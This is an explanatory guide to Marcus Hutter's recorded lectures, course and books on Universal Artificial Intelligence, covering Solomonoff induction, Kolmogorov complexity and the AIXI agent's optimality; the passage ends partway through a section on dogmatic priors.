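# Marcus Hutter's recorded lectures on Universal Artificial Intelligence and AIXI

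## What are Hutter's lectures, and what does each one cover?

Universal Artificial Intelligence (UAI) is a mathematical theory of an ideal agent that learns to act well in any environment whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. The theory's central agent, AIXI, picks the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over all such environments with more weight on simpler ones. Marcus Hutter, who developed the theory, took a doctorate in theoretical particle physics in 1996 and moved into AI research in 2000 at the institute IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland. According to the biography accompanying Hutter, Quarel and Catt's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he is now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind in London and an honorary professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, where he worked full-time until 2019. He has taught UAI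 for more than twenty years, and recordings of his talks go back to 2008.

Throughout the lectures, Hutter asks what an ideally intelligent agent would do if computing power were unlimited. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the first book on the theory, Hutter (2005) argues that unlimited computing would still leave some problems unsolved. Perfect chess would become trivial, because a program could search every line of play to the end, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because nobody has stated precisely what the problem is. On this view, AI needs a definition before an algorithm, and AIXI is Hutter's proposed definition. AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate its choices exactly in every case. Hutter compares it to minimax, the rule for perfect play in games like chess, which real chess programs only approximate.

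### Basic concepts

The theory describes all behaviour as a repeating cycle. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns an observation (such as a camera image) and a number called the reward. The reward can be very sparse. In Hutter's chess example it is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Its value is the expected total reward from following it in a given environment. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent takes into account.

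The cycle matters because an agent whose actions affect its environment has to plan. Hutter's course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start with a choice that needs no planning, between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella causes 0.1 units of discomfort on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one; sunglasses cause none in sun and 1.0 in rain. If *p* is the probability of rain, the expected discomfort is 0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.3*p*, or 0.1 + 0.2*p*, with the umbrella and *p* with sunglasses, so the umbrella is better whenever *p* is above one eighth. Carrying it does not change tomorrow's weather, so minimising each day's discomfort separately is optimal. This greedy method fails in chess, where every move changes the positions that follow and a good sacrifice loses material at first.

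A Turing machine is an idealised computer. A head moves along a tape of 0s and 1s, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which rule comes next. Because each table is finite, one can encode it as a string of bits and then number all the machines *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. A universal Turing machine *U* takes a number *i* and a program *q* and produces the output *T*ᵢ would produce from *q*. Hutter compares this to a personal computer running an interpreter for the programming language Lisp, which can do anything a dedicated Lisp machine could do. UAI needs *U* to turn "every computable environment" into a definite list, the list of programs for *U*. It also needs *U* to measure simplicity, since the Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*.

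Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every machine and input, whether the machine will ever halt. If one could, someone could build a machine *R* that, given the number *i*, halts exactly when *T*ᵢ does not halt on the input *i*. But *R* is itself on the list of machines, as *T*ⱼ for some *j*, so on the input *j* it would halt exactly when it does not halt, a contradiction. Much of what is incomputable in UAI is incomputable because of this result.

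Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis after seeing data. For hypotheses *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, and data *D*,

$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

Here *P*(*H*ᵢ) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data, and *P*(*D* | *H*ᵢ) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Suppose one coin in a hundred has heads on both sides, the rest are fair, and a coin picked at random lands heads ten times in a row. This is certain if the coin is two-headed and has probability 1/1024 if it is fair. The probability that the coin is two-headed therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1024), about 0.91.

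In the coin example, the prior came from counting the coins. We have no such count for an unknown environment, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify which prior to use. To supply one, Hutter's lectures use Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted average of all computable hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight.

### The recordings

Hutter's own list, *Lectures by Marcus Hutter*, runs from 2008 to 2022. It omits "Universal Artificial Intelligence", a recording of nearly three hours from the 2009 summer school at ANU, which is the longest early recording devoted to the agent theory itself. The site VideoLectures lists it under *Summer Schools in Logic and Learning, Canberra 2009* (2009). The podcast Cartesian Cafe (2024) published a long technical conversation with Hutter in May 2024. Hutter's bibliography, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, links to the video of the November 2024 keynote,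 and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* (2025) links to the newest lectures.

| Date | Recording | Length | Level | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | "Foundations of Machine Learning", summer school, Kioloa, Australia | 2 h 56 min | Open to beginners | Induction, Bayesian statistics, foundations of AI |
| Early 2009 | "Universal Artificial Intelligence", summer school, Canberra | 2 h 44 min | Students | The theory of the optimal agent |
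| 2009 | "Foundations of Intelligent Agents", Singularity Summit | 20 min | General audience | The ingredients of the theory, in brief |
| 5 March 2010 | "Universal Artificial Intelligence", AGI-10 tutorial, Lugano | 75 min | Researchers | The theory in one sitting |
| 2022 | "Foundations of Induction", SIG-ML&DS, London | 2 h | Technical | Induction |
| May 2024 | Cartesian Cafe conversation | Over 2 h 15 min | Technical | Prediction, then agents, at a blackboard pace |
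| November 2024 | "ASI Safety via AIXI", keynote | About 40 min | Informal | Safety of superintelligent agents |
| 14 and 17 November 2025 | "Universal Algorithmic Intelligence", Sydney | Two sessions and a Q&A | Mathematicians | The theory, variants of AIXI, approximations |

Hutter gave two lectures at the 2008 summer school in Kioloa, and only the one on foundations belongs to UAI. *Foundations of Machine Learning* (2008) comes in three parts of 64, 47 and 65 minutes, with downloadable slides, and focuses on the philosophical problem of induction rather than on methods. *Machine Learning Summer School (MLSS), Kioloa 2008* (2008) lists the other lecture, "Introduction to Statistical Machine Learning", a conventional survey of methods that runs almost two and a half hours and has about twice as many views.

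How much a lecture covers depends heavily on its length. In live notes on the Singularity Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) recorded that Hutter spent the first ten minutes on Ockham's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), induction and Turing machines, so half of the twenty-minute talk had passed before he started on decision theory. He gave a one-hour version in Australia in 2012, which is the better choice for anyone with the time. The AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release* (2010) lists the Lugano tutorial for 10:30 to 11:30, but the recording is 75 minutes long.

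The venue of the 2024 keynote is uncertain. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024) lists Hutter as an invited speaker at a meeting in Sydney on 7 and 8 November, which matches the month of the keynote. But in the transcript posted on a web forum as *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he says no earlier speaker seems to have mentioned artificial superintelligence (ASI), his term for systems far beyond human ability. That would be slightly odd at a safety forum, but possible.

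The Sydney lectures are the most current account of the whole theory. The first part, announced in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2025), was scheduled for two hours in a seminar where the audience may ask any question. The abstract lists a formal measure of intelligence, general optimality results, and variations on AIXI such as agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. After the second part, Hutter took questions with Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, who was lecturing on Solomonoff induction in the same programme. The institute links a video of that session too. Two days before the first Sydney lecture, AIML (2025), a machine-learning institute in Adelaide, hosted a one-hour talk with the same abstract, but its page has no recording.

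Hutter's *Applications of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2026) was a one-hour seminar in Cambridge on 18 February about practical uses of Kolmogorov complexity, such as reconstructing language family trees with ordinary file compressors. Its announcement doesn't link to a video. The AGI Conference also lists Hutter among the researchers at its 2026 meeting, AGI-26. The two Sydney lectures remain the latest with a confirmed public recording.

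### The course at the Australian National University

The talks draw on a full university course, versions of which Hutter taught in Munich in 2003, Helsinki in 2006 and Zürich in 2012, and at the Australian National University (ANU) from 2010 to 2019, as COMP4620 for undergraduates and COMP8620 for graduates. ANU's *Advanced Topics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) documents in detail one year of the course, which had about 25 hours of lectures, 6 of tutorials, 10 in the lab and 50 on assignments.

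The theory needs so much groundwork that the twelve-week course introduces agents only in week seven. After an overview, week two introduces information theory and Kolmogorov complexity, and week three covers Bayesian probability and universal induction. Week four covers two offshoots: the minimum description length principle, a practical rule that prefers the hypothesis giving the shortest description of the data, and a universal measure of similarity between objects. Week six covers Bayesian sequence prediction and context tree weighting, an efficient method for averaging over many simple predictors. After agents are introduced, week eight covers their theory and week nine covers approximations. The last weeks are for the project, solutions and a closing discussion.

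Students need one earlier course in machine learning, artificial intelligence or information theory, and good mathematical skills throughout. On its course page, the university describes the course as "often regarded as (one of) the hardest" of its computer science courses and provides a self-test. A student who struggles with three or more questions, even with extra time, should probably not take the course. The written exam counts for 45 per cent of the mark, and students must pass it and each assignment separately.

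In the group project, teams of five to eight students implement a scaled-down version of AIXI from a skeleton in C++. The same program must then learn small games, including tic-tac-toe, poker and Pac-Man, from experience and reward alone, without being given the rules. The project counts for 25 per cent of the mark, and each student's five-minute talk on their own share of the work counts for another 10.

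No classroom video of the course has turned up. The university's page has slides for each topic, and for recordings, Hutter's page on the 2005 book refers readers to his separate talks. The slides are unusually complete. There are nearly 400, with exercises and many proofs written out, and Hutter estimates they are enough for at least 30 hours of teaching. They also mark which sections a shorter course can drop, and point to a smaller set for a course of four to eight hours.

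### The two books

The 2005 book is a 300-page research monograph, and the course slides follow its main sequence of topics, from simplicity and prediction to AIXI and its computable variants. Springer published the hardcover in October 2004 with a 2005 copyright, so citations give either year. The book is dense, and its exercises range into research problems. Hutter has offered prizes of 50 to 500 euros for solutions to some of the open problems.

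The 2024 textbook is about 200 pages longer than the first book and much more accessible. Hutter wrote it with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, two younger researchers who had taught at ANU, and aimed it at late undergraduates. They describe it as both a prequel and a sequel rather than a second edition, because it teaches the prerequisites gently and covers the two decades of work since the first book.

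The first of the new book's six parts covers background in mathematics, probability and computability. The second covers prediction and includes two chapters on context tree weighting, which takes up only part of a week in the course. The third presents AIXI, its optimality, other universal agents and settings with several agents. The fourth covers approximations, with pseudocode and links to working programs. The fifth covers an alternative called feature reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a compact summary of its history. The last part has one chapter on safety and one on philosophy. Safety and multi-agent settings are the clearest additions, as neither has a chapter in the slides or in the 2005 book. In *Marcus' AI Recommendation Page*, Hutter says that the new book omits much of the advanced work in the old one, so a reader who wants the strongest theorems still needs both.

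### Where to start

Hutter advises students who don't know which reference to read first to start outside UAI with Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, which requires no background. For impatient readers, he recommends *Machine Super Intelligence*, the 2008 thesis of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. He suggests reading a textbook on Kolmogorov complexity before his own 2005 book, which seems right because few people will get far in his book without preparation.

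The one-hour talk of 2012 suits a curious listener with no mathematics, and the Lugano tutorial suits someone who knows a little probability. A reader interested in induction can skip the material on agents and watch the 2008 and 2022 lectures. A reader interested in safety can watch the 2024 keynote alongside the textbook's fifteenth chapter. For mathematicians, the best starting point is the Sydney material. Anyone working through the 2024 book alone will probably get most from the Cartesian Cafe conversation, which has time stamps for each topic. Kolmogorov complexity begins at 1:12, Solomonoff induction at 1:19 and AIXI at 2:11.

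## How does Solomonoff induction predict an unknown sequence?

Hutter's course slides include a puzzle from intelligence tests: which number comes after 1, 2, 3, 4? Most people answer 5, because the *i*th number so far is *i*. But the polynomial *i*⁴ − 10*i*³ + 35*i*² − 49*i* + 24 also gives 1, 2, 3, 4, and its fifth value is 29. It equals *i* + (*i* − 1)(*i* − 2)(*i* − 3)(*i* − 4), where the product is zero for the first four numbers and 24 for the fifth. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant would give any fifth number at all, so the first four numbers alone don't determine the fifth.

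Occam's razor favours 5, because the simplest rule that fits the data gives 5. An older principle, which Hutter credits to Epicurus, is to keep every hypothesis consistent with the data, including the polynomial. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined the two principles by giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

Solomonoff induction needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on taste. In another of Hutter's examples, the primes from 2 to 59 can continue with 61, the next prime, or with 60, the size of the next simple group (a basic building block in algebra). Hutter prefers 61 because primes are more familiar, but a specialist in groups might disagree.

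### Measuring simplicity

Solomonoff induction uses Kolmogorov complexity as this measure. In symbols, for a fixed universal machine *U*,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of the program *p* in bits. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the values 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) sum to at most 1 over all programs and can serve as probabilities.

A string of a million ones has a very short program. So do the first *n* digits of π, although they look random if you only count how often each digit occurs. The program needs only a fixed formula and the number *n*, which takes roughly log₂ *n* bits. Most strings have no such short program. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of *n* bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

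The definition depends on *U*, but only up to a constant. Suppose *p* is the shortest program for *x* on some other machine *V*. Since *U* can imitate every machine, it has an interpreter for *V*, and this interpreter followed by *p* makes *U* output *x*. Hence

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$$

where *c* is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every *x*. If *V* is universal too, the argument also works in the other direction, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant.

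No program can compute *K*. If one could, a second program could use it to search for the first number whose complexity is at least *m*. The second program would contain only some fixed code and the number *m*, about 2 log₂ *m* bits in all, yet it would output a number that no program shorter than *m* bits can output. For large *m* this is a contradiction. One can still approximate *K*(*x*) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has output *x* so far. But a shorter one may still be running, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether it will finish.

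### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's distribution *M* uses the same machine with random input. Imagine flipping a fair coin for each bit that *U* reads. *M*(*x*) is the probability that the output starts with *x*:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The star means that anything may follow *x*, and the sum counts each program only up to the point where *x* is complete. Every program whose output starts with *x* contributes, as Epicurus would want. Occam's razor enters through the weights, since each extra bit halves a program's contribution. The probability that *y* comes next is then

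$$M(y \mid x) = \frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

The probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs output *x* and then nothing more.

Up to a constant factor, *M* is also a Bayes mixture, a weighted average of hypotheses in which a computable distribution ν has weight 2^(−*K*(ν)). Suppose a toy mixture has only three hypotheses, "all ones", "alternating 1, 0" and "fair coin", and their shortest descriptions take 2, 3 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. After each symbol, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the symbol.

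| Seen so far | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that 1 is next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 9/14 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/32 | 17/18 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/64 | 33/34 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/128 | 1/2 |

After three ones, the total weight is 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. A fourth one would leave a weight of 1/4 + 1/128 = 33/128, so the predicted probability of a fourth one is (33/128) ÷ (17/64) = 33/34. The fair coin has not been ruled out at that point. Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that good prediction doesn't require identifying the true hypothesis first.

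A classical alternative is Laplace's rule, which starts with every possible bias of a coin equally likely. After *n* ones in a row, it gives another one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 4/5 after three ones. Worse, the rule gives zero prior probability to the exact hypothesis "always ones", so no amount of evidence can confirm it. The same problem affects the hypothesis "all ravens are black". In the toy mixture, by contrast, "all ones" starts with a weight of 1/4, and its share of the total weight reaches 16/17 after three ones.

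### The convergence theorem

If the sequence is all ones, the successive probabilities in the table multiply to 7/8 × 9/14 × 17/18 × 33/34 = 33/64. This product stays above one half however long the sequence gets, because "all ones" began with half of the total weight and never loses any. Since every probability is below 1, the product can stay above one half forever only if the probabilities approach 1 quickly.

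Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 extends this to every computable distribution. Let μ be the distribution that actually generates a binary sequence, and let *x*₍<*t*₎ be the symbols before step *t*. In the form that Hutter proves in the slides,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + O(1)$$

The left side is the total expected squared error over an infinite future. On the right, ½ ln 2 is about 0.35, and *O*(1) is a constant that depends on *U* but not on μ. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review that Hutter co-wrote, gives the bound as *K*(μ) ln 2. This is twice as large because the review sums the errors on every symbol rather than on 0 alone.

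The proof uses the fact that *M*(*x*) is at least a constant times 2^(−*K*(μ)) μ(*x*) for every string *x*. This holds because the coin flips begin with the shortest program for μ with probability about 2^(−*K*(μ)), and the later flips then supply the randomness for sampling from μ. The logarithm of μ(*x*)/*M*(*x*) therefore exceeds *K*(μ) ln 2 by at most a constant. This logarithm is a sum of one term per step, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the squared error at that step, which gives the bound.

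For a distribution with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is about 347, plus the constant. An error larger than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors in an infinite sequence is at most about 35,000. If the sequence is deterministic, a simpler bound applies. The number of wrong guesses is at most about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence, according to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

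The theorem does not specify when the errors will stop. Hutter points out that after *n* ones, *M* assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−*K*(*n*)) to the next symbol being 0, and this probability rises whenever *n* is a simple number. After exactly 2²⁰ ones, a switch to 0 is more probable than it was a little earlier, because "ones up to 2²⁰" can be written as a short program. The bound also holds only on average over the sequences that μ could produce, and it is of little use when μ is very complex or there is little data. Hutter's early paper *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents the theorem as the justification for using the method on "long sequences of low complexity".

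### Objections and replies

The theorem therefore offers almost no help with the four-number puzzle. One exercise in Hutter's course is to show that for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is one bit. Such a machine can output the string when given the program "1" and, when a program starts with 0, run *U* on the rest. On a machine like this, 29 could be the simplest continuation of 1, 2, 3, 4.

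Hutter replies that this machine is unnatural. He assumes that natural programming languages have short interpreters for one another, of less than about 100,000 bits, and acknowledges that this is an assumption, not a theorem. But 100,000 bits is 12.5 kilobytes, which is negligible compared with a gigabyte of data but far more than the four numbers in the sequence. He also suggests putting prior knowledge in front of the sequence, so that the predictor has more than four numbers to work from. This seems the better reply in practice, although it gives up on predicting without prior knowledge. In the long run, the choice of machine matters less for pure prediction, and Leike notes that the method eventually succeeds even with a terrible machine.

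Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is more sceptical. Two universal predictors both converge to the truth when a computable distribution generates the data, but on some other sequences they never come to agree. He also questions how much Occam's razor contributes, since any mixture that gives positive weight to every computable distribution will converge. He is right about convergence, but the weights still determine how many errors the mixture makes before it converges. Hutter answers that no other prior that a program can approximate from below gives better bounds, apart from constants.

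A more basic objection is that nobody can run the method, because *M* is incomputable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can be universal. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by calculating its prediction at each step and then choosing a symbol it gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

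Hutter regards *M* as a gold standard that practical methods, such as file compressors and context tree weighting, should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation of *M* on some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate *M* excludes no computable method. Each approximation also loses the universality that made *M* attractive. He cites a dilemma from Sven Neth, who argues that defenders can't appeal to approximations to answer the objection that *M* is incomputable and also appeal to convergence to answer the objection about the choice of machine, because two approximations need not converge to the same predictions. These objections don't refute the theorem, but they weaken the claim that engineers can use it to decide what to build.

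The last assumption is that the true distribution is computable. This still allows for chance, since a fair coin has a computable distribution even though its outcomes follow no program. Hutter argues that the class of computable distributions includes all valid theories of physics. Sterkenburg doubts that anyone can assess whether nature is computable, but Hutter also has an argument that doesn't depend on this assumption. Whether or not the data come from a computable source, the total log loss of *M* exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened.

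### Compression and the Hutter Prize

Log loss also links prediction to compression. A standard technique called arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor that uses about −log₂ *q* bits for a symbol to which the predictor gave probability *q*. In the toy mixture, a fourth 1 would take log₂(34/33), or 0.04 bits, while a 0 would take 5.1 bits. Better predictions make a smaller file, and a predictor equal to *M* would compress every string to at most a constant number of bits more than its Kolmogorov complexity.

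In 2006 Hutter founded a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia without loss. The idea is that a program can't predict an encyclopedia well unless it captures much of the knowledge in it. The course slides list the prize as €50,000. The current task is to compress one gigabyte under limits on computing. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry is a variant of CMIX, a program that predicts each bit with an ensemble of neural networks. Outside text compression, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) credits the prize as the original inspiration for an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor with a neural network.

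Large language models are also trained on log loss, which makes them compressors. Delétang, Hutter and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024). Genewein and colleagues recount that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0 per cent of its original size, against 61.7 per cent for the image format PNG. It compressed speech to 21.0 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC.

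These figures leave out the size of the model. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, and 70 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, far more than the one gigabyte of test data. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a model size that could compete with standard compression tools when the parameters are included. Networks of up to 20 million parameters beat those tools, but only on kinds of data they had trained on. Chinchilla's success on images and sound must therefore come from something that appears at larger scale or with more varied training data.

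### Training networks towards universal prediction

A more direct way to approximate *M* is to repeatedly pick a source at random, draw a sequence from it and train a network to predict the next symbol. The predictor with the lowest possible average log loss is the Bayes mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each is picked. Networks can come very close to this mixture in cases simple enough to check. On flips of a coin whose bias changes at unknown times, their log loss was only about 0.01 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) higher than that of the exact Bayesian method over 256 steps.

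*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Grau-Moya, Hutter and others, used random programs as the sources. The team ran them on a universal machine with limits on length and running time, and trained networks on the outputs. As the limits grow, the ideal predictor for this data approaches a normalised version of *M*. Most random programs print something trivial, so the team sampled them from a simple statistical model of program text, which yielded 137 times as many non-trivial programs. They also proved that almost any such sampling scheme preserves universality, because it is equivalent to using uniform coin flips on some other universal machine. Choosing the training data is therefore another way of choosing the machine, so Sterkenburg's question of which machine to prefer applies here too.

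The trained networks transferred some of their skill to new tasks, such as modular arithmetic and reversing a string, but were less reliable on longer sequences. In a related experiment with simpler data sources, networks trained on sequences of 256 steps were tested on sequences of 1,024. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, failed badly, and an older type got gradually worse, while the exact Bayesian method still worked well.

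In 2025 Genewein, Hutter and others applied the same theory to prompts. If a network behaves like a Bayes mixture, a prompt acts as evidence that shifts the mixture's weights. For example, a prompt of 70 heads and 30 tails prepares the network for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Any single task that had positive weight in training has a prompt that focuses the predictor on it, but a task with zero weight has none. Usually no prompt can hold the predictor at a chosen mixture of two tasks, because more evidence tends to favour one of them. Whether the best possible prompts always exist for Solomonoff induction is still open.

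Researchers dispute how far this describes real language models. Genewein and colleagues call them among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far, but also report that in experiments, leading models violated a condition that exact Bayesian predictors must satisfy. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) goes further and argues that good compression is weak evidence that a model approximates Solomonoff induction. A compressor can exploit statistical regularities without weighting programs by their length. The digits of π show the difference, because a short program generates them all, but ordinary compressors save almost nothing beyond encoding each digit more compactly.

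Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much a small training error can worsen predictions. If a network's average log loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's, its extra squared error, averaged over all environments, is at most about 0.7η. But in a single environment μ the extra error can be of the order of η · 2^(*K*(μ)), which grows exponentially with the environment's complexity. This happens because training barely penalises mistakes in rare situations. If an opening has a probability of one in a billion, a network can guess blindly for the next million steps and add no more than 0.001 bits to its average loss. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the network will make all million of those blind guesses.

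The choice of machine also matters more for a trained network than for *M* itself. If complexities measured on two machines differ by at most *c* bits, testing the network under the second machine's prior can multiply the effect of the training error η in Li and Teng's bound by as much as 4^*c*, or about a trillion for *c* = 20. Their analysis supports adding training data from the families of tasks that matter most. If a family makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the training error adds at most on the order of η/λ to the average error on that family, however rare the family was before.

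## How does AIXI choose its actions, and in what sense is it optimal?

Solomonoff induction only predicts, whereas an agent also has to act. In his course slides, Hutter builds AIXI in two steps. He starts with an agent that knows its environment's probabilities and only has to plan. He then replaces the known environment with a mixture of all computable ones, so the agent also has to learn.

### Planning in a known environment

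Call the observation and reward of one cycle a percept, *e*. Suppose the agent knows μ(*e* | *ha*), the probability of each percept after a history *h* and an action *a*. On the last step that counts, it should take the action with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it can add each possible reward to the value of the best continuation, average these totals over the percepts, and take the action with the highest average. Repeating this back to the present gives the optimal value:

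$$V^*_\mu(h) = \max_a \sum_e \mu(e \mid ha)\,\big[r + V^*_\mu(hae)\big]$$

This calculation is called expectimax because it alternates between an expectation over percepts and a maximum over actions. Against a perfect chess opponent, it picks the same moves as minimax.

Expectimax uses the whole history, while many learning methods assume that the latest observation contains everything relevant. This lets expectimax handle hidden information and long-term dependencies, but it requires an enormous amount of computation. With 4 actions and 16 possible percepts, a ten-step plan has 64¹⁰ branches, more than 10¹⁸.

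### Planning in an unknown environment

Suppose a gambling machine has two arms. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B either always pays 1 or always pays 0, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. With a horizon of one step, the agent pulls A, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 it expects from B.

With a horizon of two steps, the best plan that starts with A earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the agent starts with B and gets a reward of 1, it stays with B and earns 2 in total. If B gives a reward of 0, the agent switches to A and earns 0.6. The average is 1.3, so the agent tries B first. It explores without an exploration rule or a curiosity reward, because the information is worth more than the 0.1 it expects to lose on the first pull.

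The two possible kinds of arm B are two hypotheses about the environment, so this agent is already planning with a Bayes mixture. AIXI does the same with every program as a hypothesis. At step *k*, it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program *p* that makes the universal machine *U* output the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ … *o*ₘ*r*ₘ when it receives the actions *a*₁ … *a*ₘ as input. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(*p*)), as in Solomonoff's *M*. Everything before step *k* has already happened, and AIXI learns because programs that fail to reproduce that history drop out of the sum.

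The square bracket contains the total reward of one possible future, up to step *m*, the last one that counts. The sums over *o* and *r* weigh these futures, and each max picks the best action given everything before it. The arg max at the front returns the action instead of its value. The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them by the probability of the past would leave the best action unchanged. After the next percept, AIXI repeats the calculation with a longer history.

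### Measuring intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

The sum covers all computable environments μ (strictly, a slightly larger class that programs can approximate from below). *V* is the policy's value in each environment, and simpler environments get more weight.

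AIXI maximises Υ by definition. A policy's value in a mixture of environments equals the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. For example, a policy that earns 0.8 in an environment with weight 3/4 and 0.4 in one with weight 1/4 averages 0.7, which is also its value when the environment is picked at random with those probabilities. Υ is therefore the value of π in the universal mixture, and AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest value there. Hutter's description of AIXI in his slides as "the most intelligent agent" restates this definition and leaves open whether Υ captures what people mean by intelligence.

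A high score also doesn't require AIXI's method. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that a computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score. It can store AIXI's actions for the first *k* steps in a table and do anything afterwards, because discounting makes the later rewards negligible. Such a table exists even though nobody can compute it.

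### What Hutter proved

The prediction theorem also holds for agents. Whatever actions the agent takes, the mixture's total expected squared error in predicting percepts is at most *K*(μ) ln 2. AIXI therefore learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about actions AIXI never tries.

High reward is harder to guarantee than accurate prediction. Suppose one 20-bit password earns a reward and every other password earns nothing. Each failure rules out only one of about a million possibilities, so even an ideal agent may need about a million attempts. In general, the best bound one can hope for on an agent's mistakes grows like 2^(*K*(μ)), whereas the bound for Solomonoff induction grows like *K*(μ).

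AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher weighted average than AIXI, which already has the highest.

Hutter also proved a more informative theorem about long-run success. If there is a policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a class, then the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture of that class also achieves this. Such classes include ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy keeps returning to every state, so no mistake is permanent.

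This result also depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. If each step's reward counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, half of the remaining weight always lies within the next 69 steps, so the agent never looks far enough ahead to justify long exploration. If the reward at step *k* has a weight of about 1/*k*², the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and the theorem holds.

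The theorem's condition does not hold for the class of all computable environments, for which AIXI was designed. In the slides' heaven-and-hell example, the first action fixes every later reward. In one environment, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 to a reward of 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The agent has no evidence before it acts, so every policy fails completely in one of the two. No agent could do better than AIXI here, but the theorem still gives AIXI no guarantee for this class.

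Researchers hoped for a different guarantee, that AIXI would eventually act optimally from whatever situation it had reached. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it fails to do so in some computable environments, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts.

### When the choice of machine matters for ever

In Solomonoff induction, a bad choice of universal machine causes only a limited number of extra errors. Leike and Hutter showed that no such limit holds for AIXI. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, can be built for any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and any small threshold ε. Rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1.

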